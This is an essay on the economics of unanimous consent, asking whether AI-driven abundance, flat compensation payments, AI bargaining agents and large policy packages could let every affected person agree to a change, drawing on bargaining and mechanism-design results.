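# Whether superintelligent abundance and option search could make unanimous agreement achievable

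## What unanimous agreement demands and why superintelligence reopens the question

Under a unanimity rule, a group makes a change only if no affected person objects. Economists and political philosophers have long found this attractive as a standard of fairness, since nobody can force a loss on a person who holds a veto, but most have also concluded that large groups cannot work this way. Some writers have reopened the question because of the prospect of superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human or group of humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system is still hypothetical, but it might make the world so much richer, and search through so many more possible arrangements, that nearly every change could take a form everyone accepts. Whether this would work depends partly on the economics of paying people for their losses and partly on what people want.

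### A dam and three villagers

Suppose three villagers live along a river and someone proposes a dam. Measured in money, the miller would gain 10 from it, the farmer would gain 6 and the fisherman would lose 4. This means the miller would pay up to 10 to have the dam, and the fisherman would need at least 4 to put up with it. Each figure comes from one person's preferences, so nobody has to compare the miller's happiness with the fisherman's.

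The dam adds 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 in total. This is its surplus, from which losers can be paid. Without a transfer, the dam leaves the fisherman 4 worse off, so he vetoes it. The proposal can include a transfer in which the miller gives him 3 and the farmer gives him 2.

| | Dam alone | Dam with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | +10 | +7 |
| Farmer | +6 | +4 |
| Fisherman | −4 | +1 |
| Total | +12 | +12 |

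With the transfer, the dam is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off, by each person's own preferences. The 5 that the fisherman receives is compensation, a payment or other benefit that leaves a loser at least as well off as before. A payment of 4 would have been enough to remove his reason to object. The miller and the farmer could together pay up to 16 before the dam stopped being worth it to them, so the three can haggle over any amount between 4 and 16.

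Each number in the table measures a change from a baseline, which here is the river without a dam. If the dam already stood and the fisherman wanted it removed, he would gain 4 and the other two would lose 16, so he could never compensate them enough to win their consent. Unanimity therefore protects whatever the baseline is. The result also depends on whether the baseline is the present or the future without the change. If the fisherman is about to lose 3 to silt anyway, and the dam would bring his total loss to 4, then the dam leaves him only 1 worse off than he would be in that future.

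### Why economists were drawn to unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896 that taxation should be as fair as an ordinary purchase, in which nobody pays more for a thing than he thinks it is worth. Parliaments usually settle taxes and spending separately. Wicksell wanted each item of spending to come with its own taxes, and wanted parliament to approve the two together, almost unanimously. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) quotes his central argument that if a project is worth more than it costs, the cost can always, at least in theory, be divided so that every party comes out ahead and votes for it. If no division won everyone over, Wicksell considered this the "sole possible" proof that the project was not worth its cost.

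Thomas points out that Wicksell expected government to take on more under his scheme, because much of the opposition to useful public projects would fade once people no longer feared paying more than they had agreed to.

The argument's weak step is inferring that a project isn't worthwhile because it failed to win unanimous agreement. Suppose a dam is worth 12 to a village, and a fisherman would accept 4 in compensation. If he overestimates what his neighbours can pay and insists on 17, he blocks the dam even though it was worthwhile. Wicksell worried about this kind of obstruction, which is one reason he was willing to settle for near-unanimity.

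The starting distribution poses another difficulty. Wicksell held that consent yields just results only where people start from a just distribution, because there could be no "just part of an unjust whole", and he favoured inheritance taxes to correct the starting point. But *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) notes that this is circular, because redistribution imposes net losses on the rich, which a unanimity rule can never authorise. Growth would soften the conflict, since new wealth could go mostly to the people with least while the rich kept what they had. The rich could still veto any proposed division of the new wealth.

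James Buchanan, the American economist who translated Wicksell's essay into English, developed the idea with Gordon Tullock in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes he will be on. The rule sets how many of the group's *N* members must agree before the group acts, and two costs depend on that number.

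External costs are what a person expects to lose through other people's decisions. They are highest when any one member can act for everyone. In the chapter's example, any resident may order repairs to his own street at all taxpayers' expense, so residents order far too many. External costs fall as more people must agree, and they reach zero only when all *N* members must agree, because a person with a veto will block any decision that would harm him.

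Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people must agree. Under majority rule, if one member demands exorbitant terms, the others can turn to someone else. They can't do this under unanimity, because each voter has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)". Buchanan and Tullock also count the lost value of good bargains that people never strike, such as a worthwhile dam that stubborn voters block. Including these losses, they thought the costs of bargaining "might approach infinity in groups of substantial size".

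The rational choice is the number that minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it is usually less than *N*. Majority rule is just one of many possible compromises, and people accept such compromises only because decision-making costs are high. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that if these costs became negligible, "the rational individual should always support the requirement of unanimous consent". Negligible costs were a simplifying assumption in 1962, but a machine that brought them close to zero would make requiring unanimity something like a practical proposal.

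### Payments that winners could make and payments they do make

Most economists who judge policies got around the problem in a different way. Friedman observes in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* that almost no change affecting many people is a Pareto improvement, so an economist who insists on Pareto improvements can recommend next to nothing. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks offered a weaker test. A change passes if the winners could pay the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which were English restrictions on grain imports. The repeal hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. Kaldor called whether the landowners should actually get their money "a political question", as quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law.

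The dam passes the Kaldor-Hicks test without any transfer, because 16 exceeds 4. It fails under unanimity, because the fisherman votes on what he will receive rather than on what the miller could pay him. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, acknowledged that reforms had mostly gone through without compensation, and that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims" as a result. He did not think compensation was always due, and he added that the taxes that fund it affect production. If a reform's surplus is small, those effects may eliminate it.

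The weaker test also has a logical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change increases the supply of one good and reduces the supply of another, the change can pass the test and then its reversal can pass too. But this flaw matters less for unanimity than the fact that the test doesn't require winners to pay losers. A forecast that AI will make the world rich enough for everyone to gain is only a claim that winners could make such payments, and people with a veto would want to know which payments they will get and from whom.

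### Why large groups fail to agree, and what AI might change

The usual verdict is that unanimity is "unworkable in practice", as Econlib sums up Buchanan and Tullock's own conclusion. That verdict rests on four obstacles, and a superintelligence would affect some more than others.

Sometimes the winners gain too little to compensate the losers. If the miller and the farmer stood to gain only 2 and 1, no transfer could make up the fisherman's loss of 4. This is the obstacle that AI-driven growth would most clearly reduce, and growth would also make it easier to cover the costs of compensation that worried Hicks.

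Sometimes people have considered too few options. Perhaps a channel that lets fish past the dam would cut the fisherman's loss to 1, and nobody in the village has thought of it. Option search means looking through many possible changes and combinations of changes for one that nobody opposes, and a superintelligence should excel at it. It could combine changes into packages that people accept or reject as a whole, so that a gain on one change offsets a loss on another.

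Costly bargaining is a harder case. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the optimistic argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that uses its owner's preferences to negotiate with millions of other agents in moments. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would have to find a price that every nearby homeowner would accept. To deal with holdouts, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the least he would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at the same price for everyone. Owners are then supposed to have no reason to inflate their numbers, since doing so risks the deal without raising their payout.

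That depends on how the software sets the price. If every owner must agree, the common price has to be at least as high as the highest price any owner enters, and that owner can still gain by padding it. Krier adds penalties, including a loss of voting weight, for people who habitually name absurd prices. These would probably help, but they work by weakening the veto, so the rule would no longer be strict unanimity.

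The underlying problem is that people have reason to hide some of what they know about themselves, and faster communication does not change that. Filoso cites a theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that shows this for the smallest case, one buyer and one seller. If each alone knows what the good is worth to him, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme that runs without outside money can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. A superintelligence might get round the theorem's assumptions by inferring the fisherman's true price from his behaviour, or by bringing in outside money. Inferring prices would mean an AI that knows people's limits better than they might like.

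Abundance can even make bargaining worse. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock trace haggling to the size of the bargaining range. If the dam's surplus rises from 12 to 1,200, the fisherman still loses only 4, but he could now be paid up to 1,204 for his consent. That gives him much more reason to hold out, although he also has more to lose if the talks collapse. Buchanan and Tullock expected rational parties to reach a deal eventually, but only after wasting a good deal of effort. They expected the waste to grow with the size of the group and to be greater where members differ sharply, as they do across humanity as a whole.

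The remaining obstacle is people who would refuse every offer. More wealth and faster negotiation won't secure their agreement unless a wider search finds a version of the change that does not offend them.

### Existence, discovery and assent

Discussions of this subject often treat three questions as one: whether an unopposed change exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether people would agree to it.

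Whether there is an option that no one opposes depends on people's preferences and resources. In the village, an unopposed dam exists because the surplus is positive and the fisherman is willing to trade fish for money. If he cared about the free-flowing river in a way that no payment or redesign could satisfy, no unopposed dam would exist for even the cleverest negotiator to find. The same would be true if the farmer resented the miller's success so much that he counted it as a loss of his own.

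Discovery depends on information and search. Only the fisherman knows the figure of 4, and nobody may have thought of the fish channel yet. Three villagers can sort this out in an afternoon, but billions of people with conflicting wishes about thousands of matters could not do so without help.

People may refuse even a good offer. The fisherman may be bluffing to get a larger share, or may doubt that the miller will still be paying him in ten years. Krier concedes a version of that doubt, drawing on the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. Agreement also doesn't prove that everyone benefits, since a confused or pressured person may accept something that leaves him worse off.

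The rival views differ over which of these questions is the hard one. Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, argues that the surplus could be large enough to compensate everyone who loses out. Others place their hope in search, and think most conflicts look unavoidable only because people have examined so few alternatives. Some critics of both views reply that growth cannot give everyone high rank, so one person can rise above others only at someone else's expense. Other critics point to people who object to how their neighbours live or fare, and expect that among billions at least a few will turn down any payment. Some people share the hope but would ask for less than strict unanimity, such as a nearly unanimous vote.

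## Why abundance might let every loser be paid

Eric Drexler has made the fullest case that advanced AI could produce a surplus large enough to align most people's interests. His 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, described futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer, and his 2024 essay of the same title sets out the model behind the idea. Drexler asks for slightly less than unanimity, since he wants almost everyone to be better off than today and almost no one worse off. But economists who study bargaining have found a condition under which a large surplus could win over everyone who would agree for enough compensation, even if nobody knows how much anyone else would require.

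### Two parties and a thousandfold gain

Drexler starts with a fixed stock of resources, where conflict looks hardest to avoid. Two parties, A and B, split a total of 1 equally, and anything A gains, B loses. He then lets the total grow and asks what each party would still gain by taking more than an equal share.

He measures welfare by the logarithm of resources because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. On this scale every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A party that starts with 0.5 and ends with *x* gains ln(*x*/0.5). The table gives this gain for three possible shares of the new total.

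| Growth of the total | Equal split | 90% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| By half | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| Tenfold | +2.30 | +2.89 | +0.69 |
| Thousandfold | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

If the total grows by half and A takes 90% of it, B goes from 0.5 to 0.15 and has a strong reason to fight. Once the total has grown more than fivefold, a 10% share leaves B with more than it started with. After thousandfold growth, that share is 200 times what B had at the start.

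By then A gains little by taking more than an equal share. An equal split brings it 6.91 and a 90% share brings it 7.50. Even if A took all of the growth and left B with its original 0.5, it would gain only 7.60. Drexler weighs these small extra gains against the risk that trying to take more starts a conflict. Suppose A tries to take 90%, and with probability *p* the attempt destroys the growth and returns both parties to where they started. A's expected gain is then (1 − *p*) × 7.50, which exceeds the 6.91 from sharing only if *p* is below about 8%. Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible result of conflict, and an outcome worse than the starting point would lower the threshold further.

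A has less to lose when there is no growth. If a failed grab leaves it with a 10% share, the attempt is worth making as long as (1 − *p*) × 0.59 is greater than *p* × 1.61, which is true when the risk of failure, *p*, is below about 27%. So a party that would accept a one-in-five chance of failure in a fixed economy should settle for half when thousandfold growth is on offer.

In the talk, Drexler imagined ending poverty while everyone keeps their place in the wealth ranking. The billionaires would build starships, and the world's poorest would "only have orbital spacecraft". He hoped for policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. Ordinary growth is too slow for this. At 3.5% a year, the historical rate that the essay cites, a thousandfold increase takes 200 years. His argument depends on the increase coming within the period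 that today's decision-makers are planning for, and he thinks AI might make that possible.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) calculated in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would give every person $40,000 a year. They argue that in a rich enough world, whether the powerful give anything at all matters much more than whether they give away 1% or 10%. They limit this claim to values that a modest amount of resources can satisfy and that nobody directly opposes.

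### How much growth does to greed

The model supports less than it first seems to, because logarithmic utility doesn't reduce the motive for greed. Moving from a 50% share to a 90% share adds 0.59 to a party's utility in every row of the table, since it multiplies the party's resources by 1.8 however large the total is. The threshold falls to 8% because A loses the whole 6.91 if a grab fails.

This result depends on what A loses if the grab fails. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold whatever happens, and a failed grab leaves A with 10% of the new total. A then risks dropping from 6.91 to 5.30 for the chance of rising to 7.50, and the threshold is 27%, the same as without growth. So abundance discourages conflicts that would destroy the growth or shut one side out of it. A war between the countries building the AI might well do that. But a company that lobbies for a larger share of the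 proceeds risks only its share, so in this model abundance gives it no new reason for restraint.

Drexler recognizes part of the difficulty in a footnote to his essay. He compares someone on $100,000 a year who could go up to $200,000 with someone choosing between $100 million and $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, the two steps are equal in value, yet most people on $100,000 would care far more about the first. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on a person's starting point when judging it, and says that his argument requires "what is in effect a single-step decision" about a large expansion.

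That seems right about how most people would feel, and in effect it replaces the logarithm with a curve that flattens faster. One such curve, 1 − 0.5/*x*, levels off completely. On this scale, moving from half to 90% is worth 0.44 with no growth and 0.00044 after thousandfold growth. People with such preferences would risk the growth for a larger share only if the chance of losing the growth was below about one in 2,000.

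Once people are rich, however, they will compare shares from their new position, and a 90% share may again look well worth having. An agreement made before the growth would have to bind people who no longer see it the way they did when they signed. Much of Drexler's talk is about drafting agreements before they seem urgent, but he says less about what would hold the parties to them.

The parties at least have a good reason to agree early. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI first, so most parties would benefit from something like insurance. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of ending up with 90% of the enlarged total. The gamble is worth 6.40 to each of them, the average of 7.50 and 5.30, while agreeing now to split the total equally is worth 6.91. Once it is clear who has won, the winner no longer has this reason to agree.

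Drexler also concedes that some wants don't fit a model of resources. He thinks growth only partly eases the concern for rank, and that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic". If A has 900 and B has 100, B is 200 times richer than before but might still fear for its safety, because A has nine times as much. Drexler thinks defensive technology could make such a gap harmless, but says the question needs more investigation. This question is central to his case because B's gain of 5.30 assumes that B keeps its share.

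### Losses that only the loser can see

Drexler's two parties know exactly what each of them has and wants. Compensation is harder when only the loser knows the size of the loss.

Economists once hoped that bargaining would solve this problem. As Medema (2020) states it, the Coase theorem holds that if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources will end up in efficient use no matter who holds the rights at first. If so, even a town where everyone held a veto would agree to any change worth more than it cost.

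Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when everyone in a group must agree, the chance that the group accepts an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. They assumed that each person privately knows what a proposal is worth to him, that these values are independent, so one person's value gives no clue to another's, and that some very mild further conditions hold.

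Suppose a factory would earn its owner 4 for each resident of the town, and its pollution would cause each resident a loss of either 1 or 5, with equal odds. The average loss is 3, so in a large town the factory is almost certainly worthwhile. But every resident can veto it, and only he knows his own loss.

If the firm pays whatever people claim, everyone will claim 5, which is more than the 4 per head the firm earns. The firm can discourage exaggeration only through the risk that a high claim will stop the factory from opening. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the factory opens if a particular resident claims a loss of 1, and *q*₅ the chance if he claims 5.

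- A resident who really loses 5 must expect a payment of at least 5*q*₅, or he will use his veto.
- A resident who loses 1 could claim 5 and come out ahead by 4*q*₅. To keep him honest, the firm must leave him at least that well off, so he must expect at least *q*₁ + 4*q*₅.
- Since the two kinds of resident are equally common, the average payment is at least 0.5*q*₁ + 4.5*q*₅. The firm's average earnings per resident are 2*q*₁ + 2*q*₅.

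The firm can cover the payments only if *q*₅ is at most 0.6 times *q*₁, which means that a single claim of heavy loss cuts the factory's chance of opening by at least 40%.

Two residents can meet that condition. The factory would earn 8 in total, so it is worthwhile unless both residents lose 5. If either one claims a loss of 5, the factory's chances of opening are halved. In a larger town, one claim can have nearly that much effect only if the factory hardly ever opens. The table shows how often the factory is worthwhile and how often, in those cases, the best possible voluntary scheme could open it.

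| Residents | Factory is worthwhile | Factory is worthwhile and opens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 71% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99% | 1.6% |

Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains the same effect as a trade-off each person faces. As the town grows, a resident gives up the same amount by being honest, but the risk that his exaggeration will ruin the deal shrinks towards zero. Eventually, every resident does better by exaggerating.

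Being sure that the change is good doesn't help either. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows that agreeing would be efficient, yet the chance of agreement still goes to zero. Krier's AI bargaining agents would face the same problem, however fast they negotiated.

### One payment for everyone

Now suppose the factory earns 6 per resident instead of 4. The firm can pay everyone 5 without asking how much they lose. Residents who lose 5 break even, residents who lose 1 come out 4 ahead, and the firm keeps 1 per resident. Nobody gains by exaggerating their losses, because the payment doesn't depend on what anyone claims. The scheme works equally well for any number of residents.

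In general, the gain per head must exceed the largest loss anyone could suffer, so a little more wealth can make a great difference. If the factory earned 4.9 per resident, its chance of opening in a large town would still be close to zero, but at anything over 5 it could open with everybody's consent. Knowing that total gains exceed total losses isn't enough, because the firm has to pay each person as though he might be the worst affected.

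Ledyard and Palfrey (1990) give a formal basis for this in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*. They study a group deciding whether to pay for a shared project, in which some members find paying harder than others. When participation is voluntary, the chance of going ahead falls to zero as the group grows, as Mailath and Postlewaite found, unless everyone knows that an equal share of the cost, or an equal chance of having to pay it, would leave even the members who find paying hardest better off. A flat payment applies the same reasoning to equal shares of a gain. According to Ledyard and Palfrey, the earlier theorem's minor restrictions rule out cases that meet this exception, so the theorem doesn't count against them.

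This is probably the best argument that abundance could make unanimity easier. It doesn't require Drexler's parties to be less greedy or an AI to know what people feel. Most people would receive more than they lose, but a very rich society could afford that waste. On the 2017 figures that Bostrom and colleagues use, 5% of a world economy a thousand times larger would come to about $530,000 a year for every person alive in 2017.

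A flat payment to everyone would also reach people whom a list of obvious losers might miss. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but is exposed to the risk that superintelligence destroys humanity. They think fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. No one could compensate her after a catastrophe, so the benefits she can expect from success have to be large enough to make up for the risk. But she might not accept that risk for any amount of money, in which case the flat payment would not cover her loss.

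The person making the offer can also spoil the scheme by trying to save money. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2024) analyses a game in which a proposer divides 1 unit and needs the consent of two responders. Each responder privately knows whether he would have a low or a high amount if the talks collapsed. The high amount is less than half a unit, so the proposer can always afford to pay it to both. Over a wide range of amounts, however, she does better by opening with a lower offer that may fail. A responder with the low amount then has a reason to vote no, because this suggests that he has the high amount and may bring him a better second offer. The talks may collapse before that offer comes, even though the proposer could have afforded a deal.

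Under majority rule the same tactic backfires, because the proposer can turn to the other responder. Under unanimity she could avoid the problem by offering both responders the high amount from the start, since she would never need to offer more later. Flat payments therefore work best when the proposer cares more about agreement than about keeping the surplus, and when people believe that no better offer will follow.

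### How large the largest loss might be

A flat payment must be enough for the person who loses most, so the argument fails if losses have no upper limit. Whether a limit exists depends partly on how people value money. On Drexler's logarithmic scale, someone who becomes a thousand times richer gains 6.91, which would make up for any other loss of up to 6.91. A loss that size is as bad as losing 99.9% of everything one owns. To compensate for a loss twice as large, society would have to make the person a million times richer.

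On this scale, enough wealth can compensate for any finite loss, though the amount needed rises steeply as the loss grows. If extra wealth eventually stops adding to a person's welfare, as it does on the flatter curve that helped Drexler's case against greed, no amount can compensate for some losses. The calculation also leaves out people who refuse payment on principle or who mind what others receive.

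The size of the population matters too, because the largest of eight billion losses will be far above the average. How far depends on how quickly extreme losses become rare. Suppose the average loss, measured in money, is 1. If losses follow an exponential distribution, in which each equal increase in size makes a loss rarer by the same factor, the largest among eight billion people would be about 23. A flat payment large enough for everyone would then cost about 23 times as much as paying each person exactly what he lost. But if losses are spread the way large fortunes are, with a few vastly bigger than the rest, the largest could be over a million. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a flat payment would satisfy everyone.

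People also require larger payments as they get richer. On the logarithmic scale, the payment a person needs for a given harm is proportional to what he already has. Someone with an income of $50,000 who would accept $5,000 a year for a spoiled view would want about $5 million a year once his income reached $50 million. Buying consent cheaply therefore requires either doing it before the growth arrives or offering the growth and the unwelcome changes as a single package.

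Whether such a package compensates every loser depends on the baseline. If the village is going to become rich from AI whether or not anyone builds the dam, the fisherman has no reason to treat his new wealth as payment for his fish. The miller and the farmer still have to compensate him out of what the dam itself adds, and his price has gone up. Drexler compares the future with the present, which lets all of the growth count as compensation. He also considers it moot in practice whether any realistic future is preferable to the present, because great disruption seems inevitable in every scenario with such technology. Under a unanimity rule, however, the comparison matters because the baseline determines who has grounds for a veto.

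### Other ways around private losses

When the gain per head is smaller than the largest loss, flat payments are unaffordable, and a solution has to deal directly with people's private information about their losses. Neeman would do this by changing what people have a right to refuse. Residents with a right to clean air have reason to exaggerate their losses. If the firm has a right to pollute, residents would have to pay it to stop, so they have reason to understate their losses and pay less. Neeman's solution lies between the two. For example, the law might let the firm run at 40% of capacity without anyone's consent, but let any resident veto a higher level.

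A resident then doesn't know which way the bargain will go. If the factory ends up running above 40%, exaggerating his loss would bring him a larger payment, but if it ends up below 40%, exaggerating would leave him with a larger bill. Neeman proves that under suitable conditions a well-chosen level makes honesty worthwhile, and voluntary bargaining then leads to the efficient result. Where it doesn't, he finds that only a little coercion is needed. But the residents never consented to the first 40% of the pollution. This solution gets agreement partly by moving the baseline, and a person who wanted no factory at all has lost his veto.

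Another approach uses the fact that people's losses are often related. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) gives the example of plants that emit chlorofluorocarbons. When scientists found that these gases damage the ozone layer, many people were likely to change their minds about the plants together. A mediator who has heard from everyone else can then make a good guess about the last person's loss, which takes away much of that person's bargaining power. Pesendorfer proved that this kind of correlation makes the efficient outcome achievable in large groups.

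The payments that achieve it are very odd. In his simplest case, each resident has a loss of either 0 or 1, and those with a loss receive money only if every resident reports one. An unharmed resident thinks this far less likely than a harmed resident does, so he has no incentive to lie. Suppose every proportion of harmed residents is equally likely at the outset. In a town of a million, a harmed resident would put the chance of a payout at about two in a million, so the promised sum must be about half a million times his expected loss. And if everyone did report a loss, an efficient scheme would usually keep the plant closed, in which case harmed residents would receive nothing whenever the plant ran.

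The residents would have accepted a lottery ticket as compensation, which makes sense only for people who don't mind risk. Someone outside the town would also have to guarantee the enormous payouts. When Pesendorfer required the plant's own revenue to cover every payment, he found that the chance of agreement in a large group stays above zero, a weaker result than efficiency.

Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, found a deeper weakness in schemes like Pesendorfer's, which infer a person's loss from his beliefs about other people's losses. They fail if two people can hold the same beliefs about their neighbours but want different things, which surely happens all the time. Neeman proved that if this is possible, the chance of agreeing to pay for a shared project again goes to zero as the group grows, even when people's values are closely related. But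 the decline may be slow. The upper limit on this chance in his proof halves only when the group becomes 4,096 times larger, whereas a fourfold increase is enough when values are independent. Correlation might therefore still be useful in groups of moderate size.

A superintelligence might instead work out each person's loss by observing how he lives. Pesendorfer says the original difficulty arises because only the people affected know their true values, so an AI that also knew those values would remove it. The factory that earned 4 per resident could then pay each person what he actually lost, at an average cost of 3, leaving 1 per head to allow for mistakes. Large losses would no longer prevent agreement, provided the AI never underestimated anyone's loss by much. That condition is much easier to meet, but it is still demanding for humanity as a whole. If the AI underpaid one person in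 a million, 8,000 people out of eight billion would have reason to object.

People would also adapt to being watched. If the fisherman knew that his compensation depended on how much he seemed to love fishing, he might fish more often than he wanted to. The AI would have to rely on evidence that is hard to fake, or on records made before people knew how they would be used.

Accurate inference would also change who gets the surplus. When the factory earned 6 per resident and paid everyone 5, the residents who lost only 1 came out 4 ahead. Economists call this gain an information rent because it comes from knowing something others don't. A firm that used AI to learn every resident's loss could pay those residents 1 instead and keep an average of 3 per head. No one would be worse off than before the factory, but the residents would gain nothing from it. If using AI this way also required unanimous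 consent, the residents with small losses would have good reason to refuse unless the firm promised them part of the gain.

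## Why a wider search might find changes nobody opposes

Compensation pays people to put up with a harmful change. Another approach is to look for a less harmful change, such as a dam with a channel that lets fish pass. A superintelligence could examine far more alternatives than any parliament or planning office. But the number it would have to examine grows so fast with the number of people who must agree that speed alone would help very little. It would also need to exploit patterns in what people want.

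### Why trying options at random fails

Suppose each option is equally likely to help or hurt each person, independently of how it affects anyone else. One person then approves of half the options, two people both approve of a quarter, and *n* people all approve of a fraction 2⁻ⁿ. This fraction is about 1 in 1,000 for ten people and about 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

A machine that checked a trillion options a second for as long as the universe has existed would check about 4 × 10²⁹, enough to expect one that suited a group of 98 people. Doubling its speed would add only one person to that group. To expect an option that suited all 8.3 billion people alive, it would have to check a number of options about 2.5 billion digits long. Even if everybody liked 99% of options, only about one option in 23,000 would suit everyone in a group of a thousand.

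Real preferences have patterns that coin flips lack. Compensation already exploits one of them, since most people will give up some of what they want for money. If gains and losses are equally common and of similar size, total gains exceed total losses in half of all options. Someone who knew everyone's losses and could arrange the payments would need to look at only two options on average to find one where the winners could compensate the losers. Other patterns matter most where payment fails, either because losses are private or because people want something other than money.

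### Changes that touch few people

Most changes don't affect most people. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, ten on each of 1,000 streets, and the residents of each street have to settle its parking rules. If nobody cares about parking on other streets, the residents of each street have to look through about 1,000 options to find one that nobody opposes, which makes about a million for the whole town. Someone who drew up complete parking plans for the town at random would need about 10³⁰¹⁰ of them. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from splitting the problem up. Private information also does less harm in small groups, as it did in the factory town with only two residents.

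Krier imagines personal AI agents that would split problems up in this way. A city debating whether to ban diesel trucks has to find one answer for everybody. With Krier's agents, a family whose child has asthma would have an agent that asked a high price for letting a diesel truck into the family's street, and the truck's agent would compare that price with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital quickly, the agents along the way would lower their prices to let her through.

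Krier suggests two measures against holdouts in addition to the bargaining club, in which neighbours privately enter the least they would accept. An owner who claims his property is worth $10 million in order to block a development would have to pay tax on that valuation. Any group that vetoes a project would have to reimburse the wider public for its losses, such as higher rents. Both measures would discourage bluffing, but they would also charge people who refuse honestly. A homeowner who truly would not accept less than $10 million might be unable to afford the tax. In effect, the project would go ahead by default unless the objectors paid to stop it.

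Krier admits several limits. The outcome depends on which rights people start with and how wealthy they are. A poor farmer, for example, might sell a factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs the cash now. Courts still have to enforce the deals, and nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would replace prices with votes of equal weight so that rich people couldn't buy the result, but a vote can leave a minority worse off.

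How far this approach can go depends on how many problems are local. Krier himself cites a 1986 paper by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that side effects on other people are the norm when information is imperfect. A truck whose fumes affect one street also emits carbon dioxide, which affects everyone. And a smoking ban is local only if people elsewhere don't mind how the residents live.

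An agent also has to know what its owner wants. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of what AI agents might do to markets, describes two ways this can go wrong. People may be unable to spell out their preferences, and the agent may misread what they do tell it. Both problems are worse when more considerations matter. Selling someone's house, where price and speed matter most, is easier than choosing one for them to live in. Agents might help by noticing preferences their owners haven't put into words, such as a buyer's habit of favouring houses near parks. But Shahidi and colleagues also warn of congestion. AI-written job applications take so little effort to produce that they can swamp employers, and easily produced proposals could do the same to anyone who holds a veto.

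### Packages in which losses cancel out

When a change affects everyone, splitting it up doesn't help, but combining it with other changes may. The dam leaves the miller 10 better off and the farmer 6, but the fisherman 4 worse off. Suppose the village could also build a landing stage that would leave the fisherman 6 better off and each of the others 1 worse off. The fisherman would veto the dam on its own, and the other two would veto the landing stage on its own. Together, the two projects leave the miller 9 better off, the farmer 5 and the fisherman 2, without any payments between them.

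A package with enough measures might not even need careful design. Suppose people's gains from any one measure follow a bell curve with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 46% of people lose from it. The average total gain from *N* such measures is 0.1*N*. If a person's gains from different measures are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only √*N*. The average is then 0.1√*N* standard deviations above zero, and the chance of losing overall falls very fast as that number rises.

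| Measures in the package | Chance that a given person loses | Expected losers among 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 3.8 billion |
| 100 | 16% | 1.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 6.5 million |
| 2,000 | 0.0004% | 32,000 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1.3 trillion | 0.006 |

With slightly more than 4,000 measures, the expected number of losers falls below one. A world with ten times as many people would need only about 450 more measures, whereas the difficulty of blind search doubles with each extra person. In the 1940s, the economist John Hicks suggested that a country that kept adopting reforms with a positive surplus would eventually leave nearly everyone better off without paying compensation. Mitchell Polinsky expressed the idea in terms of probabilities in 1972.

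The weak point is the assumption that luck is independent from one measure to the next. Some people may lose repeatedly because they live in the wrong place or have skills that one reform after another makes less valuable. Suppose people's personal averages vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then about 2.3% of people, or 190 million, have a personal average below zero, and adding more measures makes their losses larger and more certain. Adding measures could leave everybody with a net gain only if the standard deviation of personal averages were no more than about a sixth of the general average.

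Deliberate search could do better here than sheer quantity. A designer who could see which people were falling behind could add measures that favoured them, as the landing stage favours the fisherman. The designer would have to find something those people want that the others can provide without losing too much.

Large packages also create a new kind of bargaining. Out of 4,000 measures, the average person would lose from about 1,840 if he looked at each alone, and his veto lets him demand that they be removed. The package can pass only if people have to accept or reject it whole, which gives great power to whoever draws it up. A single disastrous measure could also lead someone to veto the package, since thousands of small gains may not make up for losing a homeland. Hardly anyone could read 4,000 measures, let alone judge them.

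### Trades between people with different values

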